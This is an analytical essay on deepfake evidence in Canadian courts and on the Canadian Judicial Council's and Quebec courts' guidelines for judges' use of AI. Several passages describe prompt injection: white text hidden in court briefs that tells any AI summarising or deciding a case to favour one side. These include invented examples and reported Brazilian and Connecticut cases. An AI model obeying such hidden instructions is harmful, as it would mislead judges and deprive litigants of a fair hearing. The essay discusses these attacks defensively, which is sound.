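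Another exhibit was a doorbell camera picture in which the background was black and white but the man was in colour, and the judge found that someone had stitched him in. The plaintiffs said one set of messages came from Instagram and another from an iPhone group chat, yet both screenshots had what looked like the same menu bar. The metadata contained things that don't normally appear there, including a copyright claim.

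At a hearing on 12 June 2025, Maridol Mendones said that some of the people in the suspect exhibits were dead or that she could not contact them, which made the judge more suspicious. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) reports that on 11 July the court ordered the plaintiffs to explain why it should not end the case and to give sworn answers to a list of questions.

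Maridol Mendones replied that the videos did involve AI, but blamed Haas for supplying the testimonial. The judge did not believe her. According to the metadata, exhibit 6A was recorded on an iPhone 6 Plus, which is too old to run Apple's AI features. Relying on the phone's age is the weakest step in the ruling, because someone with an old phone can use an online video generator, and the judge already suspected that someone had tampered with the metadata. The comparison with exhibit 36 was much better evidence and probably enough on its own.

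The judge thought a fine was inadequate and a referral for criminal prosecution too severe. She said that excluding the proven fakes would have been "effectively toothless", because other fakes might get past the court and the plaintiffs would have lost nothing by trying. On 9 September 2025 she dismissed the case with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot bring it again. TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony* reports that in early November she refused to reconsider.

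The Council can reasonably cite this result in its favour, because the judge needed no special rule on deepfakes. Her order for sworn answers made the plaintiffs account for their evidence much as a formal challenge procedure would. But she remained suspicious of other exhibits and wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to analyse them. She could leave open whether they were genuine only because she was ending the case anyway, and she would have had to decide if the two videos had been more convincing.

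Heaton, Cleary and Navin (2026) say in *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts* that the court caught the fake because the plaintiffs had used obsolete technology. The plaintiffs also submitted a genuine video of the same woman (exhibit 36), which a more careful forger would have left out because it gave the judge something to compare the fake with.

### Why the case reports can't give a number

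Nobody has a reliable count of deepfakes in court. Mach found no reported Canadian civil ruling on an attempt to use one. Heaton and colleagues, in an article that the National Center for State Courts also published, write that there were no confirmed cases of lawyers knowingly submitting AI-generated evidence. They count more than 200 cases in which legal professionals submitted false citations or quotations generated by AI. The counts differ partly because a citation is much easier to check than a video.

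False claims of fakery leave more evidence than successful deepfakes do. In *Medow*, the judge publicly explained why the claim failed. The University of Colorado Boulder mentions another failed attempt, in a lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash, where the company's lawyers suggested that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes. A successful deepfake, however, appears in the judgment as an ordinary video that the court believed. Canadian reports may therefore record more false claims than fakes, even if fakes are more common.

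Successful false claims are hard to count as well. If a juror doubts a genuine video because of a false claim and the jury acquits, nobody outside the jury room will know why. Many cases also end in a settlement or a guilty plea before a judge writes about the evidence. A parent who hears a fabricated recording of themselves shouting may stop seeking custody, in which case the recording will never appear in a case report. Grossman told Wilbur that she had heard of family disputes in which one parent offered a recording of the other "screaming at the kids", although few written Canadian decisions deal with such material.

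The authorities can also make mistakes. In 2021 police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of teenage cheerleaders vaping. Video experts later found no sign of manipulation, and the officer who arrested her said he had relied on his naked eye.

The known cases give some support to the Council's concern about people calling genuine recordings fake, but they do not show that fakes are rare enough to ignore. As fakes improve, fewer will be detected, so a rules committee that waits for a long list of proven deepfakes may wait a very long time. Having experts examine a random sample of exhibits, including undisputed ones, would be a better way to find out how common fakes are.

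### Warning people about a fake

*The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) casts doubt on whether a court could admit a questionable video and rely on a warning to jurors. Participants watched a deepfake of a person and then answered questions about the person's guilt. Most relied on what they had seen in the video even after an explicit warning that it was fake, and this was true even of people who said they believed the warning.

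According to Red Sky Alliance's *Exposed Deepfakes Can Still Cloud Judgement*, some participants received no warning, some received a general warning that deepfakes exist, and some were told that the particular video was a deepfake. Warnings reduced the video's influence but did not remove it.

The participants were not mock jurors. They received no instructions on the law, did not deliberate, and had no other evidence to consider, whereas a jury might hear ten witnesses over two weeks. The researchers also acknowledge that the way they framed the task may explain part of the effect. Someone asked whether the speaker in a confession video is guilty may answer about the story in the video rather than the real person.

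Even so, the result casts doubt on the Council's suggestion of a limiting instruction. A judge would seldom tell jurors outright that a video is fake, because the judge would normally exclude such a video. Jurors would hear a milder warning, perhaps to consider whether someone altered the video, and even the blunt warning in the experiment failed with most people. This is the best support for Justice Lauwers's idea that someone other than the trial judge should rule on a suspected fake before the judge or jury sees it.

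General warnings also do little to help people spot fakes. PsyPost's *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes even with prior warnings* describes a study by Andrew Lewis and colleagues with 1,093 UK residents. Some participants knew that at least one video in a series was a deepfake, but they still had limited ability to pick it out.

A warning can also make people doubt things that are true. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) compared people who first watched realistic AI-generated videos with people who first watched human-made ones. Both groups then watched human-made videos, and earlier exposure to AI videos disrupted people's confidence in them. The study had only 100 participants and used short social media clips, but jurors see such clips every day before they come to court.

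Grossman told National Magazine that juries may become more sceptical of all evidence. The same article describes an Edmonton woman, identified only as P, who kept a box of smashed phones, broken glasses and photographs of the bruises her husband gave her. He was charming in public and violent in private, so photographs were among the few things that could show what happened at home. If jurors stop trusting photographs, people like P will lose far more than people who were injured in front of several witnesses.

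### Whether a false claim of fakery pays

The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend in survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a politician's scandal, and some also saw the politician dismiss the story as misinformation. *The Liar's Dividend* (2025) reports that this false claim won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but mostly failed when they had seen it on video.

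That is fairly reassuring for courts, because it suggests that people don't easily give up what they have seen. It also fits the experiment on warnings, in which people kept relying on a video they knew was fake. But the experiments took place before anyone could make a convincing video by typing a sentence, and trust in video may have fallen since. An accused person also needs only to raise a reasonable doubt, not to win over many voters as a politician does.

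On this evidence, the Council is right that an unsupported claim of fakery should fail. Judges seem able to apply that rule when they give reasons, as in *Medow*, but juries do not give reasons. If lawyers begin to tell juries that any video could be a deepfake, without evidence about the video in the case, a judge may need to bar the argument, since an instruction afterwards may not undo its effect.

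## What the Council lets judges use AI for

The Council's evidence guidance warns judges about AI in material that other people bring to court, but its AI-use guidelines encourage judges to use AI themselves, within limits.

One argument for allowing these uses is that judges already get similar help from people. Law clerks, usually recent law graduates, research points of law for them, and assistants proofread their drafts. People accept this help as long as the judge decides the case. If AI can do some of the same work faster, people may get their judgments sooner. A ban would also be hard to follow. Felsky and Eltis pointed out in 2024 that Google and Microsoft had already put generative AI into their word processors and email programs, so some judges might be using it without realising. A general warning about risk wouldn't help those judges work out which uses are safe.

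### The 2024 edition

Dr. Martin Felsky and Professor Karen Eltis prepared the first edition of the guidance. The Canadian Judicial Council (2024) credited the drafting to its Technology Committee of judges and an academic expert, and called the guidance "aspirational and advisory".

The document opens by barring judges from delegating their authority to decide, "whether to a law clerk, administrative assistant, or computer program", however capable the clerk or program is. Felsky and Eltis's reason, taken from a New York commission on judicial conduct, is that a judge who relies too heavily on people who are not judges is no longer independent. They encourage judges to use the support they have, such as a clerk's answer to a legal question, a spell-checker or dictation software, because none of this amounts to deciding a case.

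Seven guidelines follow:

1. Protect judicial independence. Whoever chooses a system's training data and design influences its answers, so a company or government department that supplies AI to the courts could end up influencing judgments.
2. Use AI in keeping with the courts' core values and judicial ethics. AI output can contain biases, and some tools may shut out people with disabilities.
3. Pay attention to the law that applies to the tool itself. Its developers may have trained it on copyrighted or personal material without permission, and a court should not become complicit in that.
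4. Hold AI tools to strict standards of information security. A system might expose details from a sealed court file, and a judge who uploads a draft judgment to a free translation website puts private information at risk.
5. Use only tools that can explain their output in terms people understand. Anyone affected by the output can then contest it, much as a judge's written reasons give the losing side something to appeal.
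6. Track what the tools do to the court. Administrators should assess a tool's likely effects before introducing it, preferably through a pilot project, and keep assessing it because the technology changes quickly.
7. Train judges and staff and give them technical support. People who don't understand a tool are poorly placed to notice when it goes wrong.

The requirement of an explanation, read strictly, would rule out a lot of generative AI. A chatbot will explain its answer, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the program reached the answer.

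Most of these guidelines are for chief justices and court administrators, who buy the software and set the rules for it. A judge with a 400-page affidavit to read would have learned from the 2024 edition not to upload it to a free website, but not whether a secure program could be used to summarise it.

### Escott's criticism

Daniel Escott made a similar complaint in *CJC AI Guidelines for Canadian Courts Leave Room for Improvement*. Escott, a research fellow at a University of Victoria lab on AI risk and regulation with experience drafting such guidelines, welcomed the principles but thought courts would struggle to put them into practice. For example, the Council told courts to train people and track the impact of AI, but did not say what the training should contain or how to carry out an impact assessment. He also wanted advice on choosing a tool and fitting it into a court's existing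 work.

Escott objected that the Council had grouped different kinds of AI together. A program that drafts text might invent a case, while a judge might refuse someone bail by relying on a program that predicts whether an accused person will reoffend. He wanted separate advice for each kind, and more about the rights to privacy and a fair trial.

Escott also called the guidelines premature and said the Council should have waited until courts had tried AI and worked out best practices. This fits poorly with his request for more detail, since those same courts were asking what they were allowed to try. The early advice does seem to have been useful. In a 2026 survey by Canadian Lawyer, eleven courts said its principles shaped how their judges approach generative AI.

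Escott also said the Council had invoked judicial independence without explaining how AI threatens it. The Supreme Court of Canada has identified three parts of independence: security of tenure, financial security and administrative independence. Escott argued that AI could affect only the last, which the court defined narrowly in 1985 as control over matters such as assigning judges, scheduling hearings and directing staff. This is a fair reading of the case law, but it leaves out the purpose of those protections, which is to let judges decide each case without outside pressure. A program whose training makes it consistently play down one kind of claim could influence judges even if their schedules and salaries are fully protected from interference.

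Escott also found no robust requirement to keep a human in charge. The ban on delegation already covers who makes the decision. The more serious gap was that it did not cover how carefully the judge must check the material a program supplies.

One reader replied to Escott that the Council was right to be cautious because it does not fully regulate judges, and each court should settle its own approach to AI. That explains why the Council can't impose detailed rules, but it can still offer detailed examples, as it did in 2026.

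### Three groups of tasks

The second edition replaced the first two years later. The law professor Amy Salyzyn (2026), in *Summarize This?*, gave the Council credit for its "ongoing thoughtful engagement" with the subject before looking closely at one feature of the new text. Along with the new emphasis on encouraging use, the biggest practical change is an appendix that sorts tasks into three groups. Vernier (2026), in *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge*, gives these examples:

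| Group | Examples | What the judge must do |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | Administrative and drafting help; organising documents; chronologies of undisputed facts; summaries; improving the form of a text the judge wrote | Check the summaries afterwards |
| High-risk | Finding inconsistencies in the evidence; identifying ranges of sentences or damages; translating draft reasons for judgment | Verify the result independently |
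| Inappropriate | Putting court documents into tools outside the court's control; settling questions of law or fact; assessing credibility; exercising discretion; deciding guilt or sentence | Avoid these uses altogether |

An invented case shows how the groups divide up a judge's work. Joanne, a cyclist, is suing a delivery company whose van hit her. She has no lawyer and has filed 900 pages of medical records. The judge could have the court's AI tool sort the records by date, draw up a timeline of the facts both sides accept, and summarise each specialist's report. After writing the reasons for judgment, the judge could ask the tool to make the sentences clearer.

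Using AI to compare the driver's testimony with what the driver told the police, or to search earlier judgments for the usual range of damages for a broken shoulder, would be high-risk. The judge alone must decide whether the driver was telling the truth, who caused the collision and how much Joanne should receive.

Vernier describes the last group as prohibited, although the guidelines are advisory. The label makes little difference for most of these tasks. For example, if a judge let a program decide that someone was guilty, an appeal court could overturn the verdict regardless of the guidelines, because the accused was entitled to a judge's decision.

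The appendix gives Escott much of the detail he asked for, at least about particular uses. Macintosh Zheng, the former litigator who tracks invented citations, told Mach that lawyers and adjudicators keep asking him which tasks are suitable for AI, and that the Council has now answered "in a very useful way". He expects judges and administrators to get better at spotting where AI can help. Quebec's courts published their own guidelines in September 2026. Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026) reports the lawyer Dmitry Shniger's complaint that those guidelines list prohibitions without explaining proper use, a complaint that applies less to the Council's lists.

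Clear lists also protect the public. A judge who knows that AI is acceptable for summaries but not for credibility findings has less reason to experiment in private, and a colleague who sees a judge using AI for an unacceptable task can cite the list.

### How much checking can catch

The first two groups are only as safe as the judge's checking, and some mistakes are much easier to catch than others.

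If a summary of Joanne's records says that a surgeon operated on her left shoulder, the judge can check that in the surgeon's report. But if the summary leaves out a physiotherapist's note that she still could not lift her arm after eight months, the judge could confirm that every sentence is accurate and never learn about the note. Someone has to read the records to be sure that nothing important is missing, and the summary was supposed to save that work.

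Trials offer some protection against this, because each side's lawyer draws the judge's attention to whatever helps that side. A good lawyer for Joanne would have quoted the physiotherapist's note, but she has no lawyer and may have filed it without realising that it mattered. Summaries are therefore riskiest for people who represent themselves, and a judge in such a case would do well to read the records with the summary as a guide.

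Ranges of damages and sentences have the same weakness. Looking up each case the tool cites will reveal any that it invented or misread, but not the similar cases it failed to find (say, three in which judges awarded twice as much). "Independent" verification should therefore mean a separate search by the judge or a clerk, not just a review of the tool's list.

Canadian courts often publish judgments in both English and French. A small translation error, such as turning "may" into "must", can change what a judgment requires. A judge who reads only one of the languages well can't check an AI translation, so a bilingual lawyer or professional translator has to do it.

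Finding inconsistencies is probably the hardest task on the high-risk list to keep within the Council's limits. The Council lets a tool look for contradictions in the evidence but not assess credibility, yet judges often assess credibility partly by looking for contradictions. If the tool lists nine contradictions in Joanne's testimony and two in the driver's, the judge may already be inclined to believe the driver. But some of the nine may be trivial, such as a date that is wrong by a day, and a truthful witness describing a painful event may contradict herself more than a liar with a prepared story. The judge should at least run the same comparison on both sides' witnesses and check the transcript before giving the totals any weight.

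Chief Justice Richard Wagner, who chairs the Council, took a slightly different position a few months before the second edition came out. Bronskill (2026) reported for The Canadian Press that Wagner thought AI might summarise documents but should "never be used in the analysis of the facts and the law" to reach a judgment. Looking for contradictions in testimony and working out a range of sentences both seem to be at least the beginning of such an analysis. The two positions are compatible if Wagner meant only that the judge must do the final analysis, but on a stricter reading the Council now allows more than its chair had suggested.

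Some errors may come from the parties. Vernier reports that the second edition covers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to an AI program in the material it will read. For example, the delivery company's brief could contain white text on a white background, invisible to a human reader, telling any program that summarises the document to describe Joanne's injuries as minor. The program might follow that instruction. This can affect even the tasks the Council considers appropriate, and a judge who checks the summary only against the visible text may notice that it is poor without suspecting why. The court's technical staff are better placed to stop such attacks, for instance by removing hidden text from documents before the tool reads them.

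The Council also addresses autonomous AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves and are already common outside the courts. A hidden instruction could do more harm through an agent than through a program that only writes summaries, because an agent with access to the court's systems might send a message or move a file as well as mislead the judge.

### Tools the court controls

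The ban on putting court documents into outside tools affects almost everything else on the lists. In 2024 Felsky and Eltis warned individual judges about the privacy risks of free editing and translation websites. The 2026 version is broader and covers any tool the court doesn't control. A judge with a personal chatbot subscription can't use it to summarise Joanne's records, even though summarising is an appropriate task, unless the court has brought that service under its control.

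One reason for this is that Joanne had to give her medical records to the court to sue, and she did not agree to share them with a software company. Felsky and Eltis also wanted courts to consider what an AI provider might do with any court information it could access. A court can negotiate limits on how the provider stores and reuses that information, but a judge who accepts a consumer product's standard terms cannot.

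Judges can therefore do most of what the Council encourages only if their court supplies a suitable tool. Without one, a judge may still be able to ask a chatbot a general question that reveals nothing about a case, but cannot use AI to sort, summarise or translate the file until the court provides one. Vernier reports that the Council has also set out how courts should govern these tools, from evaluation before deployment to continuing checks afterwards. Evaluation takes money and technical staff, which guidance alone does not provide. Escott warned after the first edition that most courts could not introduce AI responsibly in the short term without a change in funding.

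Macintosh Zheng made an argument about fairness when he asked Mach why only Bay Street should get the benefits of AI. Bay Street is a Toronto street whose name is also used for the city's financial district and its big law firms. Those firms can afford good AI tools and people to manage them. If they use AI to produce longer and more elaborate submissions, a judge without comparable help has more to read in the same hours, and everyone else waiting for that judge waits longer.

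It is a good argument for buying courts proper tools, but a weaker one for expecting litigants to benefit equally. A well-funded court in a large city may get a secure tool years before a small northern court, so Joanne's wait for a judgment could depend on where the van hit her. Macintosh Zheng's claim about efficiency is plausible for sorting documents and correcting drafts, where checking is quick. For summaries and legal research, the time saved depends on how long the judge spends verifying the output.

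### Disclosure by courts and by judges

Individual judges normally don't have to tell the parties that they used AI. Mach reports that the Council compares AI to other help that judges use without announcing it, such as law clerks, legal researchers, translation software and grammar checkers. When a judge uses AI only for administrative, organisational or editorial help, the judge alone remains responsible for the work.

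The second edition requires courts to be transparent about which AI tools they use and how. A court should be ready to explain how it evaluated and approved each system, how it keeps the system secure, what the system does, and who makes sure that its use remains fair and consistent with judicial independence.

So Joanne could find out that her court has approved a program for summarising medical records, how the court tested it, and who supervises it. But she would not normally learn whether the judge used it on her records.

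This division has practical advantages. A court approves a tool once, and experts, journalists and lawyers can then examine the choice for everyone's benefit. If they find that the tool often leaves out physiotherapists' notes, the court can fix or withdraw it. Joanne could do little with a sentence at the end of the judgment in her case saying that the judge had used AI, unless she also knew how the tool worked. Because ordinary office software now includes AI, judges who had to disclose every use would soon attach the same sentence to every judgment.

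Kathryn Manning, the litigator on Ontario's AI subcommittee, told Mach that lawyers want to know that the judges they appear before "have the tools to deal with this really quickly evolving area". She added that nobody can be an expert in everything, and that technology wasn't part of a judge's job a few years ago. Manning was talking about digital evidence, but her point also supports openness by courts about their own software, because if judges can't all be experts, the public needs some assurance that someone competent has examined the software they use.

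A court's openness about AI is useful only if the information is specific. Lawyers could not test a notice that "the court uses AI responsibly to support its work." A useful notice would name the program, list the tasks the court has approved it for and give its error rate in testing. The Council says courts "should be prepared to explain" these things, which could mean publishing them or answering only when asked. Publication is much better, since a self-represented litigant is unlikely to know what to ask.

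The rule for individual judges also allows exceptions, because the Council says only that disclosure is not *generally* necessary. High-risk uses are the obvious candidates. If a tool's list of contradictions played a real part in the judge's decision not to believe Joanne, the reasons should at least identify the contradictions that mattered, so that she can challenge them on appeal even if she doesn't know that a program found them.

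### Is an AI tool like a law clerk?

The rule on disclosure depends heavily on the comparison with law clerks. A clerk may read the file before the hearing, write a memo on the law and suggest changes to a draft. The parties seldom learn what the clerk contributed. They accept this because the judge signs the judgment and is responsible for all of it. If the clerk misstates a case and the judge repeats the error, an appeal court corrects it as the judge's error, without needing to know how it arose.

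A Federal Court decision that Felsky and Eltis cite, *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), supports this view. The applicant had challenged an immigration decision partly because AI contributed to it. Justice Brown held that the decision's validity depended on its reasonableness, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used". The case concerned a government official, not a judge, and it would not excuse a judge who let a program decide. But the same reasoning applies to research and editing. If the judge's reasons are sound and deal with the evidence, it matters less what software the judge used to find a document.

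If a clerk finds an important case that neither side mentioned, a careful judge tells the parties about it and lets them respond before relying on it. The judge should do the same when an AI tool finds the case.

A judge can ask a clerk "how sure are you?" or "did you read the whole report?" and usually get a meaningful answer, but an AI tool can answer just as confidently when it is wrong as when it is right. Felsky and Eltis warned that AI can appear infallible and so "induce misplaced trust and undue reliance". They also said that humans might eventually be unable to verify AI content. If that happens, judges will be formally responsible for work that nobody can properly check.

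An AI program can also affect many more cases than a clerk can. A clerk with an odd view of shoulder injuries may influence one judge for a year, and other clerks will have different views. If several courts adopt the same program, a slant in its summaries could affect thousands of cases in the same direction, and no single judge would see enough of them to notice. This is the best reason to hold courts, and not only judges, responsible for the tools they choose.

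A clerk also works for the court, under its confidentiality rules, and a judge can usually find out whether the clerk has a connection to one of the parties. The government, which is a party to every criminal prosecution, may be a major customer of the company that makes the AI software. A clerk who noticed instructions hidden in white text in the delivery company's brief would report them rather than follow them, as an AI tool might.

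At least one Canadian court treats AI differently from a human assistant. Canadian Lawyer found that the court's judges follow the Council's guidelines, but its law clerks may use generative AI to support judicial work only in limited circumstances. For example, they may use the AI-generated summaries on CanLII, a free legal database, to find their way around a case, but they may not cite those summaries directly. There would be little reason for this rule if using AI were like asking another clerk. One good reason for it is that a judge may not be able to tell from a clerk's memo that a program did the reading and that the memo therefore needs extra checking.

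The comparison therefore works well for some tasks and poorly for others. When a tool corrects the judge's grammar, the judge can see the original and every change, so an announcement would be pointless. But if a tool selects which 10 of Joanne's 900 pages the judge reads closely, neither the judge nor Joanne can see what it passed over. The Council's division of tasks into appropriate and high-risk does not quite match this difference, since it lists summaries as appropriate, alongside help with wording.

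A small change would address much of the problem without requiring judges to report every use of AI. A judge who relies on an AI summary of evidence from a person without a lawyer could show the summary to both sides and ask whether anything important is missing. Joanne might not know how to write a legal argument about her medical records, but she would probably notice that the summary left out her arm.

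## The case for tighter limits on judges' use of AI

Asking Joanne to check an AI summary of her medical records assumes that the judge should have used AI to summarise them. Some Canadian courts and lawyers want to keep AI further from the evidence than the Council does, and Quebec's courts have set out this stricter view in detail. On 4 September 2026 the province's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts released a ten-page document, *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (guidelines on judges' use of generative AI). The courts say in it that they are not encouraging judges to adopt the technology, whereas the Council's second edition, released less than seven weeks later, does encourage them to.

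### A Supreme Court case that does not exist

In March 2026 the Montreal newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec Superior Court judge had cited a nonexistent Supreme Court of Canada case. According to CBA National's *Evolving use and misuse* (2026), the decision involved a $120 million judgment, and nobody has confirmed the allegation that the judge used AI. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) reports that the episode gave judges a sense of urgency as they worked on rules.

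A citation to a nonexistent case is a strong sign of AI use, but it doesn't show who used the AI. The judge could have copied the citation from a lawyer's brief without looking it up. In either case, the Quebec courts make the judge responsible for the accuracy of every fact, quotation and authority in a decision, and the judge cannot blame an error on a tool.

### What Quebec's courts allow and rule out

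The four courts say that judges may consider using generative AI, with caution, for these tasks:

- correcting, revising, rephrasing or translating text that the judge has already written, except draft judgments
- administrative work unconnected with judicial reasoning
- putting facts that the judge has already identified into chronological order
- producing a strictly descriptive summary of testimony, a document or a sequence of events
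- finding information in a specific document, as opposed to searching the open web

The judge must check everything the tool produces against the original source, such as the transcript or the judge's own notes.

The courts advise against using AI to do legal reasoning, analyse facts, assess evidence or credibility, decide the outcome, or draft the analysis in a judgment. They also advise against using it to look for outside information that could influence the decision unless the parties have had a chance to respond to it. They call these recommendations, although the wording is sometimes firmer. For example, they say AI "must not be used" if its purpose or effect is to assess credibility or interpret disputed facts.

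A judge may use AI to write a descriptive passage, such as the history of a dispute, and include it in a text after checking it thoroughly, but may not use AI to fix the grammar in a draft judgment. This odd-looking difference is probably due to confidentiality. One side could learn from a leaked draft who is going to win, whereas a leaked chronology would usually do much less harm.

### The missing tool

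None of the four courts has an approved, secure generative AI tool for its judges, and the courts give this as a reason for caution. A judge who wants to use AI normally has to use a commercial product that runs on a company's computers. The courts tell judges not to put into such a product any draft judgments, notes on current cases, or material protected by a law or court order. Judges must also leave out confidential or identifying details and make sure the product's settings stop the company from training its software on what they enter.

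These precautions rule out or restrict much of what the list of tasks allows. If a judge wants a descriptive summary of a witness's testimony, for example, the courts advise against submitting the recording, because nobody has evaluated a tool for that purpose, and against submitting the judge's notes. A written transcript might be acceptable, but only after someone has removed everything that could identify the people in it. Removing those details from 900 pages of medical records could easily take longer than reading the records.

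The Superior Court of Québec had already tried a more secure arrangement. Its *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes how 22 volunteer judges used nine specialised AI assistants over 98 days, ending in March 2026. The assistants ran inside the provincial justice ministry's Microsoft 365 system. They could revise and translate text, find provisions in statutes and check citations, but the court did not authorise them to draft judgments or interpret the law.

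Of the 19 judges who answered the final survey, 89% wanted to keep using the assistants and 63% recommended a broader rollout. They had volunteered for the trial, so other judges may be less enthusiastic. The court planned to make the most popular assistants permanent, yet five months later its chief justice signed guidelines stating that no approved tool was available. The plan and the guidelines may be consistent, since running a trial with 22 judges is very different from providing a tool for four courts.

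The pilot also showed that a secure environment does not solve every problem. The court told judges never to submit confidential information, even within that environment, and could not guarantee that all the data would stay in Canada. The citation assistant produced a hallucination during testing. Midway through the project, a Microsoft update changed how the assistants behaved, and the team had to retest everything.

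The court started the pilot partly because several judges were already using AI without supervision. According to CBA National, law professor Amy Salyzyn thinks a growing number of Canadian judges are probably using AI in ways that even their colleagues may not know about. She calls undisclosed or unapproved AI use "shadow AI". One risk is that a court can't check the documents going into a tool for hidden instructions if it doesn't know the tool is being used.

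Such instructions have already turned up in court filings. In May 2026 a Brazilian court fined two lawyers for hiding white text in a submission, instructing any AI that read it to decide in their clients' favour. The court's AI system apparently caught it. In August a Connecticut judge caught a similar trick by noticing odd white space on the page. The Brazilian case suggests that an approved tool can help defend against this kind of attack, but a policy of abstaining would not give that protection to judges who use AI anyway.

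The limits on drafts and notes could be relaxed if a secure tool arrives, and the four courts plan to review their guidelines as such tools become available. Their other reasons for caution would remain. They say that the opacity of AI systems alone justifies a careful approach, and a secure system may be just as hard to understand as an insecure one. They also regard judging as an inherently human act that depends on deliberation, respect for dignity and moral responsibility. *The Use of AI in Canadian Courts*, a scholarly paper, similarly argues that judges often have to weigh emotional information and the wider consequences of their rulings, and that AI's mechanical decisions do not replicate this.

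The argument about responsibility is stronger than the one about ability, because it would still apply if AI became better than judges at legal analysis. But Quebec's courts and the Council both forbid judges to delegate decisions, so neither argument explains much of their disagreement. They disagree about the work that comes before a decision, and whether some of it is already part of judging.

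### One judge, two sets of guidelines

The judges of Quebec's Court of Appeal and Superior Court are federally appointed, so both the Council's guidance and the Quebec guidelines are addressed to them. Only the Quebec guidelines are addressed to judges of the Court of Québec and the municipal courts. The chief justices of the Court of Appeal and the Superior Court signed the Quebec guidelines and also sit on the Council because of their positions.

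| Task | The Council's second edition | Quebec's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative work | Appropriate | Possible if unconnected with judicial reasoning |
| Improving the wording of the judge's own text | Appropriate | Possible, except for draft judgments |
| Chronologies | Appropriate for undisputed facts | Possible for facts the judge has already identified |
| Summaries | Appropriate if the judge checks them | Possible if strictly descriptive and checked against the source |
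| Translating draft reasons | High-risk | Not recommended |
| Finding inconsistencies in the evidence | High-risk | Not recommended |
| Identifying ranges of sentences or damages | High-risk | Not listed; permits searches of specified documents only |
| Putting court documents into outside tools | Inappropriate | Possible after vetting, without confidential or identifying details |
| Assessing credibility or deciding the case | Inappropriate | Not recommended |

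Quebec's guidelines advise against using AI to assess evidence, though they do not mention inconsistencies by name. An optional checklist at the end advises against asking a tool to evaluate "credibility or consistency".

Quebec's courts are stricter on most tasks but more permissive about outside tools. They would apparently allow a judge to put a vetted document into a commercial product if the document contained no protected or identifying information.

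If Joanne's case were before the Quebec Superior Court, a judge following both documents would have to apply the stricter rule each time. Under the Council's rule, the judge could not put her records into a commercial chatbot, even with her name removed. Under Quebec's rule, the judge could not use AI to polish or translate the draft judgment. The judge could still use AI to edit a speech or find a section in a long statute, but could hardly use it for the case itself.

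Neither document is binding, and a judge who avoids AI breaches neither, so the two create no legal conflict. But a judge who relies on the Council's permission would be going against the advice of their own chief justice. Most judges in that position will probably follow the stricter advice, so the Council's encouragement may have little effect in Quebec until the courts there approve a tool.

The Council's advice carries some weight in Quebec. In *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, Blake (2026) discusses a Quebec Superior Court ruling that set aside a labour arbitrator's decision, and says the arbitrator wrote the reasons with the help of AI. The University of Ottawa describes the finding more cautiously, saying that the reasons appeared to rely on several nonexistent authorities, which suggested to the court that the arbitrator might have used AI. The court drew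 on the Council's guidelines to assess the risks, even though the Council does not oversee arbitrators.

### Can a summary be neutral?

Both documents allow summaries, but Quebec's courts add that a summary must not interpret, evaluate or draw conclusions. The title of Salyzyn's October column on the Council's second edition, *Summarize This?*, raises a good question about whether to use AI to summarize a case file.

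The four courts let AI help with descriptive selection, which means reporting what someone said or wrote, and in what order, so that the judge can check it against the source. They reserve for the judge normative selection, which means deciding what is relevant, decisive or believable.

Summaries are hard to keep on the descriptive side of that line. A tool that reduces a 300-page transcript to three pages leaves out about 99% of the text, and whatever the judge's prompt, the selection of the remaining 1% reflects a view about what matters. This is more obvious when the prompt is "summarise the evidence about the shoulder injury", because the tool must then determine what counts as evidence about the injury.

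Small changes in wording can also affect how a judge sees a witness. Suppose the van driver testified, "I think the light was green, but the sun was in my eyes." A summary that reads "The driver testified that the light was green" makes him sound more certain. One that reads "The driver admitted that the sun was in his eyes" makes the same testimony sound like a confession. A judge who compares either version with the transcript may find it accurate enough and still come away with a different impression of the driver.

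The distinction works much better for something closer to an index. A tool could list each subject that came up in the driver's testimony, with page numbers and the name of the lawyer asking the questions. The judge could check the list quickly and use it to find passages, but would still have to read the ones that matter. As a summary becomes shorter and more useful, it depends more on how the tool selects what is relevant.

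The Council would do better to treat AI summaries of contested testimony as high-risk, along with the search for inconsistencies, since both can shape the judge's view of a witness before the judge has read the evidence. A summary of a statute that the judge already knows well, or of a procedural history that neither side disputes, is fairly safe.

Quebec's optional checklist also suggests that judges work out their own analysis before consulting the tool, and keep a record of it. This reduces the risk that the first account a judge reads will influence everything afterwards. It also removes most of the time the tool would save, because a judge can't analyse evidence without reading it. The courts accept this, warning that checking can cancel out apparent gains in efficiency.

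### Kyla Lee's argument about independence

In *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision Against You?* (2026), the lawyer Kyla Lee makes a similar case on constitutional grounds. Lee begins with section 11(d) of the *Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms*, which guarantees people charged with an offence a fair and public hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal. Independence means that the judge decides free of influence from the government, the parties or anyone else. Lee argues that an AI system whose reasoning even its designers can't follow should have no role in trials that this guarantee covers.

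This idea of independence is broader and better than Escott's. But section 11(d) covers people charged with offences, so it would not help Joanne in her lawsuit. Other parts of the constitution protect the independence of superior court judges in civil cases.

The Superior Court of Québec's pilot illustrates the concern about judicial independence more concretely than opacity does. The AI assistants ran on the justice ministry's system, and the government is a party to every prosecution. The court says the ministry could not see judges' conversations with the assistants. The court still wants to develop its own technical staff so that it depends less on outside partners, and it cites judicial independence as one reason.

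Lee also relies on *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre*, in which a trial judge copied large parts of the plaintiffs' written arguments almost word for word into the judgment. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying does not automatically invalidate a judgment. Courts presume that a judge did the job properly unless a reasonable person would conclude that the judge did not consider the issues and decide them independently.

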